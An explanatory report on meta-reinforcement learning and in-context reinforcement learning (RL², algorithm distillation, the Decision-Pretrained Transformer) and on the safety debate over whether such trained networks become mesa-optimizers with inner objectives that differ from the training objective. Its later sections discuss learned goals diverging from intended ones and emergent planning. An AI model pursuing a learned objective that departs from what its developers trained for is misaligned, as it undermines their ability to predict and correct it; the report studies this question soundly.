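# Meta-reinforcement learning and in-context reinforcement learning as cases of nested objectives

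## How a trained network can learn within a trial

In meta-reinforcement learning, a training algorithm produces a system that can then learn new tasks quickly on its own. In the memory-based form, that system is a neural network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed after training. The network still gets better at an unfamiliar task because it keeps a record of what it did and what reward followed, and this record changes what it does next. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. One learning process has then produced another, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether the trained network has a goal of its own and, if so, whether that goal has to be the one that training optimized.

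A robot experiment in *VLRLA* (2026) is a simple example of learning within a trial. The robot has a green plate, a yellow plate and a power adapter in front of it. It is told to put the adapter into "the plate", but not which one. The right plate earns a reward of 1 and any other outcome earns 0, and the robot's control network receives this reward after each attempt. Across 44 runs, the success rate rose steadily after the network received its first reward.

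### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then gives it a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. The return is the sum of rewards over a stretch of interaction, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A standard algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise its expected return.

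An environment is partially observable when the observations leave out something that matters for the choice of action. The robot above, for example, can see both plates but not which one gives the reward. A good policy therefore has to depend on what has happened so far, not just on the latest observation. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that all meta-reinforcement learning problems are partially observable. The hidden fact is which task the system currently faces. Past rewards are part of the evidence about it, so the network here receives the reward as an observation, which is unusual for partially observable problems.

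An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, such as one attempt at a maze. A trial is all of the network's interaction with one sampled task. It may contain several episodes, and the network keeps its memory throughout. These definitions follow *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), one of the two papers that started the current line of work. The other, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), swaps the terms, so an "episode" there contains many "trials". Beck and colleagues call the longer period a "trial" or "lifetime". From here on, this report uses the *RL²* definitions, even for experiments originally described with the terms swapped.

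### How RL² works

A reinforcement learning system of the time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master one Atari game, while a human player needed about two hours. Duan and colleagues attributed this gap to the lack of a good prior, which meant the system had to learn everything about the world from scratch. They proposed using a slow reinforcement learning algorithm to produce a fast one, and called the method RL² for that reason.

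The slow algorithm is the outer learner, which changes the network's weights across many trials. The inner learner is the process by which the network changes its behavior during a trial while its weights stay fixed. Calling it a learner does not imply that it has a goal.

1. The outer learner draws a task from the task distribution, the collection of training tasks with their probabilities, and the network starts with a blank memory.
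2. At each step the network receives four inputs: the current observation, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise.
3. The network combines these with its hidden state, a vector of numbers that a recurrent network passes from one step to the next. Out come a new hidden state and a choice of action.
4. When an episode ends, the same task starts over, and the hidden state carries across the boundary. It goes back to blank only when the trial ends and a new task arrives.
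5. After a batch of trials, the outer learner changes the weights in the direction that raises the return of whole trials.

The last step is where the method departs from ordinary reinforcement learning with a memory. For trials of K episodes with T steps each, the meta-training objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,M}\left[\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{(k-1)T+t}\;r_{k,t}\right]\right]$$

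Here θ stands for the weights, M for a task drawn from the distribution p(M), π_θ for the policy that the weights define, and r_{k,t} for the reward at step t of episode k. The outer expectation averages over tasks, and the inner one averages over what happens within a task. The discount continues through the whole trial rather than restarting with each episode.

This formula counts only reward and has no separate term for learning. But if different tasks call for different behavior and nobody tells the network which task it faces, a network that ignores its history will score badly on average, while one that uses the early steps to identify the kind of task will score well. Because learning within the trial raises the score, training tends to produce it. The Bayes-optimal policy achieves the best possible score. It is the policy with the highest expected return when tasks come from the distribution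 and beliefs about the current task follow Bayes' rule. Beck and colleagues describe RL² as a direct approximation of that policy.

Beck and colleagues give a more general version of the formula in which the first few episodes of a trial do not count. This suits cases where a designer can allow a practice period, and it reduces the penalty for risky exploration. It changes only how the outer learner adds up the rewards, not the rewards within each episode.

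During training, the system uses the same reward value in two ways. The network receives it as an input at every step, and the outer learner uses it as the score for updating the weights. After training, the network still receives reward as an input, but the outer learner no longer uses it to update the weights.

### What the first experiments found

The simplest tests used multi-armed bandits. In a bandit problem, a player has a fixed number of pulls to spread across several arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The player has to balance exploration (trying arms to learn about their probabilities) against exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best). Duan and colleagues drew each arm's probability uniformly between 0 and 1, trained networks on problems with 5, 10 or 50 arms and 10, 100 or 500 pulls, and averaged the total reward over 1,000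 bandits.

They compared the networks with algorithms that people had designed for exactly this problem. Thompson sampling draws a guess about each arm from the current beliefs and pulls the arm with the best guess. UCB1 pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The Gittins index is the Bayes-optimal method when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted, though in practice one has to approximate it. A selection of the results:

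| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network does about as well as the specialized algorithms until the trials get long. The ten-pull results deserve little weight, since a greedy player who always pulls the best-looking arm also gets 6.6 there. With 100 pulls and ten arms, the greedy player gets only 77.1, so the network's 83.5 is evidence that it explores sensibly.

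When Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins method's choices, it matched the Gittins score, which the network in the bottom row had not. So the architecture could implement a better inner learner than the one reinforcement learning had found. They attributed the shortfall to a weak outer learner. The discount may also have contributed. They trained with γ = 0.99, so that, seen from the first pull, a reward on the last of 500 pulls has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one, while the table counts every pull equally. Either way, training did not produce the best behavior that the objective, or the architecture, allowed.

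A second set of tests used random environments with ten states and five actions, where actions also change the state. Over ten episodes, RL² collected 156.2 in reward, against 150.2 for the best of the designed algorithms. Over 100 episodes it collected less, 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues explain the early lead by arguing that ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities that describe such an environment, and that a network trained for exactly that horizon stops exploring sooner.

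The maze experiment looks most like learning in the everyday sense. The network sees a first-person image and has to reach a target at an unknown place in a random maze. It gets a reward of +1 for reaching the target and loses 0.04 per time step and 0.001 for hitting a wall. Each trial has two episodes in the same maze with the target in the same spot, so the best plan is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second. In 1,000 new small mazes, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In mazes larger than any in training, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. The second episode took no more steps than the first in 91.7% of small mazes and 71.4% of large ones.

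These numbers come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights. Even this network sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. It also made no further progress when Duan and colleagues ran it for more episodes. In the small mazes, episodes three to five took 42.6 to 43.9 steps, slightly more than the second. The network had learned the behavior that was rewarded in two-episode trials, which is much narrower than learning to keep improving at mazes indefinitely.

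### The parallel proposal from DeepMind

Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, developed nearly the same design at the same time. They used a reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network on a set of related tasks, with inputs that included the last action and the last reward. They wanted to see whether the inner learner would pick up regularities shared by the training tasks, whereas Duan and colleagues had mostly used tasks with little structure.

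In one set of two-armed bandits, the arms were linked, so that if one gave a reward with probability p, the other did so with probability 1 − p. Networks trained on these bandits learned about both arms from pulling either one, and did better on them than networks trained on independent arms. An inner learner of this kind keeps the assumptions of its training tasks, so training on linked arms hurt performance on independent ones.

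Another task came from Harry Harlow's studies of monkeys in the 1940s. Two unfamiliar images appear. Within a trial, choosing one always earns a reward and choosing the other always brings a penalty. The first choice can only be a guess. Successful networks chose correctly from the second presentation on, with images they had never seen in training. Only 43% of training runs with the best settings performed this well, so training did not reliably produce this strategy.

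Wang and colleagues drew a strong conclusion. The network, they wrote, comes to implement "its own, free-standing RL procedure", which can differ from the outer algorithm in arbitrary ways. Some of the evidence for this is hard to dispute. They set the learning rate to zero before testing, so the improvement within a trial had to happen in the network's activations. And in bandits whose payoffs drifted over time, the network's choices fitted a higher learning rate when the drift was fast, although the outer learner's own learning rate has nothing to do with how fast a bandit drifts. (A further experiment, on a two-step decision task, suggested planning, though Wang and colleagues suspected a simpler mechanism.)

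They also ran a control in which they removed reward from the network's inputs but still trained the network on reward as before. Performance on the bandits dropped to chance, so the network needs to observe reward in order to adapt. The control does not show whether the network treats the reward input as a clue about which arm is good or as the thing to maximize, because removing it would hurt performance in both cases.

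### From recurrent networks to language agents

The original RL² did not work well on harder problems. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, collect later results on simulated locomotion and robot manipulation in which it improved a little at first and then hardly at all. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, kept the principle but replaced most of the components, and got much further. Their Adaptive Agent uses a Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, as its memory. It trained in a simulated 3D world on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with an automatic curriculum that favored tasks at the edge of its ability. Trials had one to six episodes. On new tasks, its score rose with further attempts in over 80% of cases, and on 30 hand-made tasks it improved about as fast per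 attempt as human players. Unlike in the bandit tasks, the network receives a description of its goal as well as its past reward. It often has to discover how the world works, for instance which objects combine into which others.

Researchers now use the same scheme to train language models as agents. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave a small model up to three episodes at the same task, had it write a reflection after each failure, and trained it on reward across the episodes, with later ones discounted. In the game Minesweeper, the resulting agent won 44.1% of the time on the first attempt and 74.4% within three. The best conventionally trained model won 52.0% of the time on the first attempt but only 55.1% within three. Other methods also use several episodes but combine the rewards differently. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026)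 trains on the reward of the final episode alone, while *Connect the Dots* (2026) gives each episode a return that averages its own reward with those of later task-solving episodes.

### Base objective and mesa-objective

Safety researchers discuss such systems using vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because the definition depends on the system's internal process, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in the bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching.

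A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the criterion by which it selects among networks the base objective. If the selected network runs its own search, it is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion that guides its search is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training. Many networks may have no mesa-objective, because they act well without searching. The paper also uses a looser term, behavioral objective, which applies whether or not a network searches. It is the goal an observer would infer from the system's behavior with a perfect method of inferring goals from actions.

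Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious about meta-learning than later retellings suggest. They distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which designers set out to build an optimizer because optimizing is the task. They allow that meta-learning can work through mesa-optimization, citing both 2016 papers and reporting what those papers "claim". They write that this research "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers of any existing machine learning research". A footnote goes further and credits Duan and colleagues with demonstrating that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. But adapting to reward does not by itself amount to a search guided by a represented objective, and neither 2016 paper examined its networks for such a search.

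The paper also says that a network able to store state across episodes would favor mesa-optimization, and calls such an architecture "completely hypothetical". That description is false if "episode" means what it does in Duan and colleagues' work, since RL² had stored state across episodes three years earlier. It makes sense only if "episode" means a whole trial, the unit that the outer learner scores.

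### Three candidates for the objective

The "objective" of a network trained with RL² could mean three things. The first is the meta-training objective, which is the expected return over a whole trial, averaged over the task distribution. The outer learner optimizes this objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The second is the in-episode reward, the number that the task gives at each step and that the network may receive as input. The third is the behavioral objective, the goal that best describes what the network competently achieves, especially in situations unlike training. If the network contains a mesa-objective, that would explain its behavioral objective, but its behavior may still be directed at a goal without one.

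Even when training works as intended, the best action under the meta-training objective can differ from the one with the highest immediate reward. Wang and colleagues built a bandit with eleven arms and five pulls per trial. One arm pays 5, nine pay 1, and the last pays between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which arm pays 5. On the first pull, this informative arm yields 0.55 on average, while any other yields 1.4. Over the whole trial, however, pulling the informative arm once and then the good arm four times earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the other arms one by one until the good one turns up. The trained network pulled the informative arm first, which would look like a mistake to anyone who judged its goal by the reward of that one pull.

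The behavioral objective can differ from the meta-training objective because training only tests behavior on the tasks it includes. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching the door and reaching something red earn the same reward in every training maze, but the two objectives would lead to different behavior in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Not every failure comes from a difference in objectives. When Duan and colleagues' network forgot where the target was, it became worse at its task, but nothing suggests that it was pursuing some other target.

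The in-episode reward and the behavioral objective are harder to distinguish. In training, a high reward reading is reliable evidence that the last action was good for this task, and it is also what the outer learner optimizes. A network that uses the readings as evidence about which arm is best would pull the same arms in every training trial as a network that acts to make the readings high. Their behavior would differ only if someone changed the reading without changing the rest of the task.

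## Algorithm distillation: learning to improve by imitating learners

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced algorithm distillation at DeepMind in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. As in RL², the network receives reward as an input, but reward is not part of the training objective. The outer learner trains the network only to predict the recorded actions of another learner, yet the trained network still earns more reward as a trial goes on.

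Algorithm distillation is based on the observation that a learning algorithm, seen from outside, is a policy whose input is everything that has happened so far, over many episodes. Its weight updates are how the past affects its next action. A record of a learner's training is therefore a set of examples of a function from histories to actions, and a network can learn this function by ordinary supervised learning.

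### The method and its loss

1. Draw a task from the task distribution and train a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on it from scratch until it masters the task. This is the source algorithm.
2. Store every observation, action and reward from the run, including the early fumbling. Do the same for many other tasks, with a fresh run for each.
3. Cut stretches that span several episodes out of these learning histories, and train a Transformer to predict each action from what came before it.
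4. Freeze the weights and give the network a new task and an empty context. The network samples an action from its own predictions, and the action, the reward and the next observation join the context. Once the context is full, the oldest steps drop out.

The loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)}\,\middle|\,h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

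Here a_t is the action that the source algorithm took at step t of history n, o_t is the observation at that step, and h_{t-1} is the record through the previous step. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the actions the source took. Rewards appear only inside h, as part of the input the network uses to predict the action.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derived what a perfect minimizer of this loss would do. With x_t for the context and M for the task, it is

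$$\pi^*(a_t\mid x_t)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid x_t)\,P(a_t\mid x_t,M)$$

The network infers which task it probably faces and acts as the source would on that task. This inference makes no difference if the context holds the source's complete history. The source chose its action from that same history without being told the task, so the ideal network copies the source. The inference matters when the context holds only part of the history, because the network must then infer what the source had already learned.

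This also explains why the context has to cover more than one episode. Within a single episode the source's policy barely changes, so a network can predict the actions well by identifying the fixed policy that produced them and continuing it. The improvement is only visible across episodes. When Laskin and colleagues varied the context length, the first signs of learning appeared at about one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four.

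To measure the effect of forgetting, Ma and colleagues gave their networks 50 pulls on a bandit, then a stretch of random actions with no reward, then 50 more pulls on the same bandit. A network with a short context lost its earlier results during the gap and had to explore again. Another version, which compressed old context into a small fixed memory, performed about as well as the source algorithm even when the gap was four times as long as in training.

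### What the distilled networks learned

Laskin and colleagues chose environments in which the observation does not reveal the task. In Dark Room, the network sees only its own coordinates on a 9 × 9 grid and has 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal. A harder version has a 17 × 17 grid and gives a reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the network must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. Watermaze is a 3D environment with a hidden platform and camera images as input. They also used a ten-armed bandit. An upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) generated the learning histories for the bandit, and standard deep reinforcement learning generated the rest. They used 2,000 histories for the grids and 4,000 for Watermaze.

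The most informative comparison was with expert distillation, which uses the same network and the same long context but trains on records of agents that have already mastered their tasks. It mostly failed to improve on new tasks, so a long context is not enough unless the training records show behavior getting better. Expert records contain no searching, so they don't prepare a network to look for an unknown goal. In another test, the researchers filled the context with part of a half-trained source agent's record. Expert distillation stayed roughly at that agent's level, while algorithm distillation kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

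RL², which could practice in the environments for a billion steps, was an approximate upper bound. Algorithm distillation matched its final performance on the grids and came within 13% on Watermaze. On the bandit, where rewards were mostly under odd-numbered arms in training and mostly under even-numbered arms in testing, the distilled network did nearly as well as UCB, but RL² did not. This is probably because training to maximize reward encourages RL² to favor odd arms, whereas UCB, and so a good imitation of it, starts out treating all arms alike.

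Algorithm distillation needs many training tasks. On Dark Key-to-Door, networks trained on 18 or fewer tasks did not learn within a trial on new tasks. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and the best networks were trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

### How an imitator can learn faster than its source

In these experiments the network needed far less experience on a new task than its source did, even though a perfect copy should learn no faster. This is partly because the deep learning sources ran many copies in parallel (100 on the grids) and pooled their experience. Each copy's record shows rapid improvement that drew on the experience of all of them. A network trained on these separate records learns to improve at that rate from a single stream of experience.

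The same effect appeared with a source that had only one copy. Laskin and colleagues ran it for 2,000 episodes on each task and kept every tenth episode, leaving 200. Each remaining episode reflects ten more episodes of learning than the one before it, so the network must improve by that much per episode to predict the data accurately. On a new task, it makes this improvement after seeing one episode instead of ten. This works only if one episode contains enough evidence, which it often does in these environments because a single reward reveals where the goal is. The source needs many small weight updates to learn the location, which the network can read from its context. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* identifies these gradual updates as the main reason imitators inherit poor behavior from their sources.

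The comparison somewhat favors the network because it counts only experience on the new task. The network has already trained on thousands of histories from similar tasks, while the source starts from nothing. The source also ended up with slightly higher scores.

### Predicting the best action instead

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, kept supervised learning but changed what the network predicts. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a set of interactions from some task, which may be entirely random, together with a state, and it predicts the optimal action in that state:

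$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j}-\log M_\theta\!\left(a^*\mid s_{\text{query}},D_j\right)\right]$$

D_j is the first j interactions, M_θ is the network, and a* is the optimal action, which the researchers can compute because they know each training task. The action to predict here depends on the true task, which the network cannot see, whereas in algorithm distillation it depends only on the history so far. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) puts the two methods in one framework.

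The network explores, although nothing in this training requires it to. When it faces a new five-armed bandit with an empty context, the lowest loss comes from giving each arm a probability of 20%, because each arm was the best one in about a fifth of the training tasks. If the network then samples its actions from these probabilities, it tries different arms, and the probabilities concentrate as rewards come in. In the experiments, this performed as well as Thompson sampling and UCB. When Lee and colleagues gave the network random interactions from a 10 × 10 Dark Room, with an average total reward of 1.1, it went on to collect 61.5. Algorithm distillation used random data less effectively, because it trains the network to act somewhat better than the behavior in the context, and that may still be far from the best.

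Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling to whole tasks: draw one task from the current beliefs, act optimally for it during an episode, then update the beliefs. Lee and colleagues proved that their network produces the same distribution of behavior, under these assumptions:

- The network reproduces the conditional probabilities of its training data exactly.
- The training data cover every state and context that can come up.
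- The actions in the training contexts depended only on what was observable at the time. Demonstrations by an expert who knew the task break this condition.
- In tasks with more than one step, the network also sees the earlier states and actions of the current episode, and training includes such sequences with optimal actions. Without them it could act on a different guess about the task at every step.

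The networks in the experiments did not have the last feature, and the first holds only in the limit of infinite data, with a sufficiently expressive network. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that trained networks in bandit tests consistently violate conditions that any posterior sampler must meet, even when their performance closely matches that of Thompson sampling.

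Even a perfect posterior sampler can perform worse than the Bayes-optimal policy. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, the informative arm is never the best arm, so it would never be the correct answer in a Decision-Pretrained Transformer's training data. An ideal Decision-Pretrained Transformer would therefore never pull that arm, whereas the network Wang and colleagues trained on reward does.

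### Three quantities in one Dark Room run

Algorithm distillation involves a source objective, an imitation loss and an in-episode reward. Suppose the source algorithm is training to maximize its expected return on a single Dark Room task, whose goal lies to the right of the start. Early in the run, the algorithm moves left and gets no reward. Over hundreds of episodes, its updates make moves to the right more likely because those lead to reward.

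The Transformer later trains on this record. At the early step, the correct prediction is "left". A network that gives "left" a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.61 there, and one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.22. The outer learner therefore pushes the network toward the useless move at the early step, and toward the good move only at later steps, where the source had learned to make it. The network's predictions don't change the rewards in the record. Those rewards affect training only by helping the network predict the source's moves, since the source goes to a square more often after being rewarded there.

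Suppose the network gets a new task with the goal in a different square. When it happens to reach the goal, a reward of 1 enters its context. Its weights stay fixed, but it returns to that square more often, as the source did in the records. Laskin and colleagues write that return maximization "emerges from modeling the learning histories". The source's updates made it earn more reward over time, and the network learned to imitate that improvement from the records. Training with the same loss on histories of an algorithm that minimized reward should produce a network whose reward falls during a trial.

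The meta-training objective in algorithm distillation contains no reward to maximize, and it can even penalize a network for learning faster than the source algorithm it imitates. A network that went straight to the goal after its first reward would have a higher loss at every step where the source algorithm was still wandering. In RL², by contrast, a better inner learner always scores better on the meta-training objective.

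Adding reward back to the training objective usually helps. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) kept the Transformer and the stored records but trained the network to estimate each action's future return and pick the action with the highest estimate. Across the grid-world datasets, the best variant scored 28.8% higher than algorithm distillation on new tasks and the simplest scored 16.6% higher, though algorithm distillation was slightly ahead on some of the smallest datasets. The difference matters most when the recorded behavior is bad. If the recorded actions are random, past rewards don't help the network predict the next action, and a network that imitates the records perfectly also acts randomly. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on such records, using the observed reward plus the estimated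 value of the best next action as the target. These networks did much better than networks trained to predict the recorded actions.

### Is the distilled network a mesa-optimizer?

When the algorithm distillation paper appeared, AI safety researchers discussed online whether it had produced a mesa-optimizer. Some thought it had, and called the result a proof of concept for a powerful implicit mesa-optimizer. If they were right, current architectures could easily end up with the wrong inner objective. Others concluded only that models trained to imitate agents can behave like agents, and saw no evidence that a model trained for some other purpose would suddenly develop an agent inside.

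The most detailed objection was that the tasks are too similar and too easy. Dark Room tasks differ only in the position of the goal, and one reward reveals it. A network could do well with the simple rule of returning to the spot where an earlier episode reached a reward, or wandering like a beginner if none did. This rule also explains why expert distillation fails, since nearly every expert episode ends in reward and the network has no chance to learn what a missing reward means. On this view, strong evidence for a general learning algorithm would be a network that trained on Dark Room and then learned a very different task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes.

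The published results do not exclude this rule. It would have to handle two locations in the right order for Dark Key-to-Door and work from images for Watermaze. But Laskin and colleagues always tested on the same kind of task as in training, so the network could have learned the version each task needed. The bandit result is harder to explain this way because the network handled a reversal of the pattern it had trained on, though a rule of returning to rewarding arms might also produce that result.

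Even a network that had learned a general learning algorithm would not necessarily be a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training selects a network by its outputs and doesn't select directly for any particular inner objective. In algorithm distillation, those outputs only have to resemble the source algorithm's. Even one of the people who saw a mesa-optimizer in the results found no sign that the network gave up reward in early episodes to gain more later. RL² training favors such a sacrifice whenever it raises the return of the whole trial, whereas in algorithm distillation it lowers the loss only if the source algorithm made the same sacrifice.

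## The view that the network contains a second learner with its own objective

On this view, training produces a second learning algorithm inside the network, and that algorithm can have its own objective. The case for this view is stronger for networks trained on reward than for those trained to imitate, because a reward-trained network's inner learner only has to earn reward and need not resemble any existing algorithm. There is good evidence for the second algorithm but much weaker evidence for a separate objective, and some arguments treat evidence for the algorithm as evidence for the objective.

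### One learning algorithm gives rise to another

Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* that the brain does something like RL². In their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex, an area heavily involved in planning and decisions, until the activity there carries out its own learning procedure. They argued that three conditions are enough for this: a recurrent network that receives recent actions and rewards, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts its weights, and a series of related tasks. Under these conditions, "one learning algorithm gives rise to a second, more efficient learning algorithm". They called the second algorithm full-fledged because it balances exploration against exploitation, represents value and gradually improves the policy.

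One simulation resembled the drifting bandits of 2016. With its weights frozen, the network again learned faster when payoffs were volatile, as people do on the same task, and about 37% of its units tracked the volatility. The learning rates that best described its choices were orders of magnitude above 0.00005, the rate of the algorithm that trained it. The size of that gap means little, because the training rate scales changes to weights, while the inner rate scales how far a single outcome moves the estimate of an arm's value. It is better evidence of a second learner that the inner rate changed while the weights stayed fixed.

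Experiments in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* separated the two kinds of learning in mice. Over many sessions, the mice got better at adjusting their choices from one attempt to the next. This improvement depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, which is part of the prefrontal cortex. Expert mice no longer needed those changes to learn within a session.

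These results concern how the second algorithm learns, not its objective. Wang and colleagues describe differences in learning rate, exploration and the use of task structure. In their 2016 experiments, the network received as input the same reward that was used to train it, so nothing in the setup favored a difference between the two algorithms' objectives.

In 2020, a widely read post on an AI safety forum called the 2018 result a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization. Botvinick had said that the second algorithm appeared without the researchers setting out to build a meta-learning system. The post argued that if such general conditions are enough to produce a mesa-optimizer, training may strongly tend to produce them. Critics replied that the result was ordinary conditioning on past observations. The post also raised a difficulty for the alarming reading. If human brains contain such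 a nested learner, it is odd that people do not regularly suffer catastrophic conflicts between the two levels. Perhaps the inner systems are not very powerful optimizers.

The published experiments were less accidental than this suggests. Wang and colleagues deliberately gave their networks the last action and reward, adapting an older meta-learning design. A better example of an unplanned inner learner is a navigation experiment that they reinterpreted in 2016. A network had to find an object in one of four alcoves of a maze, and the object's location changed with each trial. The network needed about 100 steps to reach the object the first time and about 30 on later visits. The researchers who ran the experiment had not described it as meta-learning.

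### Are the conditions for RL² the default?

Lee Sharkey generalized from cases like this in Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post for the AI safety company Conjecture. He argued that RL² needs four conditions, and that ordinary reinforcement learning usually meets them:

1. The agent's observations correlate with reward. It can then learn to recognize when it is getting closer to something valuable.
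2. Its observations correlate with its past actions. It can then judge whether those actions helped, which requires some representation of the task it is in.
3. It has a memory that persists over time, so it can refine that representation as evidence comes in.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks. With only one task, a fixed sequence of actions would be enough.

Unlike the conditions from 2018, these do not require anyone to feed the reward to the network. In most games and robotics environments, the agent can see what its actions did, and reward tends to come from visible states. Useful agents also tend to need memory, and an agent without internal memory can sometimes store information in its surroundings. On the fourth condition, Sharkey pointed out that even a single maze is a narrow distribution of tasks if the starting position varies or the agent's choices are partly random. He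 called this argument "admittedly somewhat pedantic", but concluded that RL² is "pretty much inevitable in most interesting settings".

The 2016 experiments give some support to the list. The networks without a reward input failed on bandits, where nothing else in the observation reveals the reward. Sharkey treats bandits as an exception for this reason. In the maze with four alcoves, a network that had no memory and saw only the current image never got faster at returning to the object.

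But meeting the conditions does not guarantee an inner learner. The task based on Harlow's monkeys meets all four, yet most training runs fell short of top performance, and with a simpler network only 26% reached it. The conditions make learning within a trial useful, but the outer training process can still fail to produce it.

The fourth condition is also too loose. Suppose an agent starts at a random place in a fixed maze and can see where it is. A fixed rule that assigns a move to each position solves every version of the task, so the agent has nothing to learn. Learning within a trial helps only if the tasks differ in something that the agent cannot see at first and that changes what it should do. Sharkey acknowledged that his argument blurs the boundary between RL² and an agent "merely adapting during a task", and his conclusion depends heavily on that blurring. If any adjustment to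 recent events counts, then nearly every agent with a memory does RL², but this is no reason for alarm. Under a narrower definition of RL² as learning an unfamiliar task from feedback, the conditions are still common but no longer cover nearly every agent.

Yang and colleagues deliberately train language agents across repeated attempts to acquire strategies that "improve [their] own learning dynamics". For such agents, it no longer matters whether an inner learner would arise by accident, but the inner learner's objective is still an open question.

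### Does planning follow?

The worry is about agents that search or plan, and Sharkey did not consider RL² dangerous in itself. He gave three reasons to expect larger RL² systems to plan, all of which he called weak. First, some agents already behaved as if they planned. Second, the human prefrontal cortex seems to implement RL² and is also central to planning. The third reason, which he found the most convincing, comes from a 2019 analysis by Ortega and colleagues. It holds that RL² training approximates the probability that an action is optimal, averaged over possible tasks and weighted by how likely each task is given the history so far. A network could approximate this average by simulating a few likely versions of the task, predicting the consequences of different actions in each, and choosing the action that does best on average, which Sharkey noted looks like planning. He also allowed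 that a network might learn shortcuts that approximate the whole average at once.

The average is poor evidence for planning, because the ideal network in algorithm distillation computes an average of the same form, and an imitator does not have to plan. The recipe also gives the wrong answer in the eleven-armed bandit described earlier, where one low-reward arm reveals which other arm gives a reward of 5. Within each imagined version of the task, the best arm is already known, so information has no value. The recipe would score an ordinary first pull at 1.4 + 4 × 5 = 21.4 and the informative arm at 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, so it would skip the informative arm. The trained network pulls that arm first, but it does not have to plan to do so, because the informative arm is in the same place in every trial and training can build in the habit of starting there.

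Wang and colleagues tried a more direct test of planning, borrowed from neuroscience. The agent chooses between two options, each of which leads to a different state 75% of the time and to the other option's usual state 25% of the time. One state gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose an option leads to its unusual state and a reward follows. An agent that repeats rewarded choices will pick the same option again, while a planner will switch, because the other option leads to that state more often. The trained network switched. But an agent that does not plan can behave the same way if it represents the situation in the right way, and they suspected that this was how their network worked.

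Much stronger evidence came from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin a level with one wrong push. Sharkey had asked for someone to study the internals of the type of agent that seemed to plan in this game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this for a recurrent network that had learned the game without being given a model of it. They could read from its activations where it would later move and push boxes. They then edited those activations to make the agent take the long route in levels that also had a short one. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases when the edit concerned the agent's own path, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned a box's path. Random edits of similar size mostly failed.

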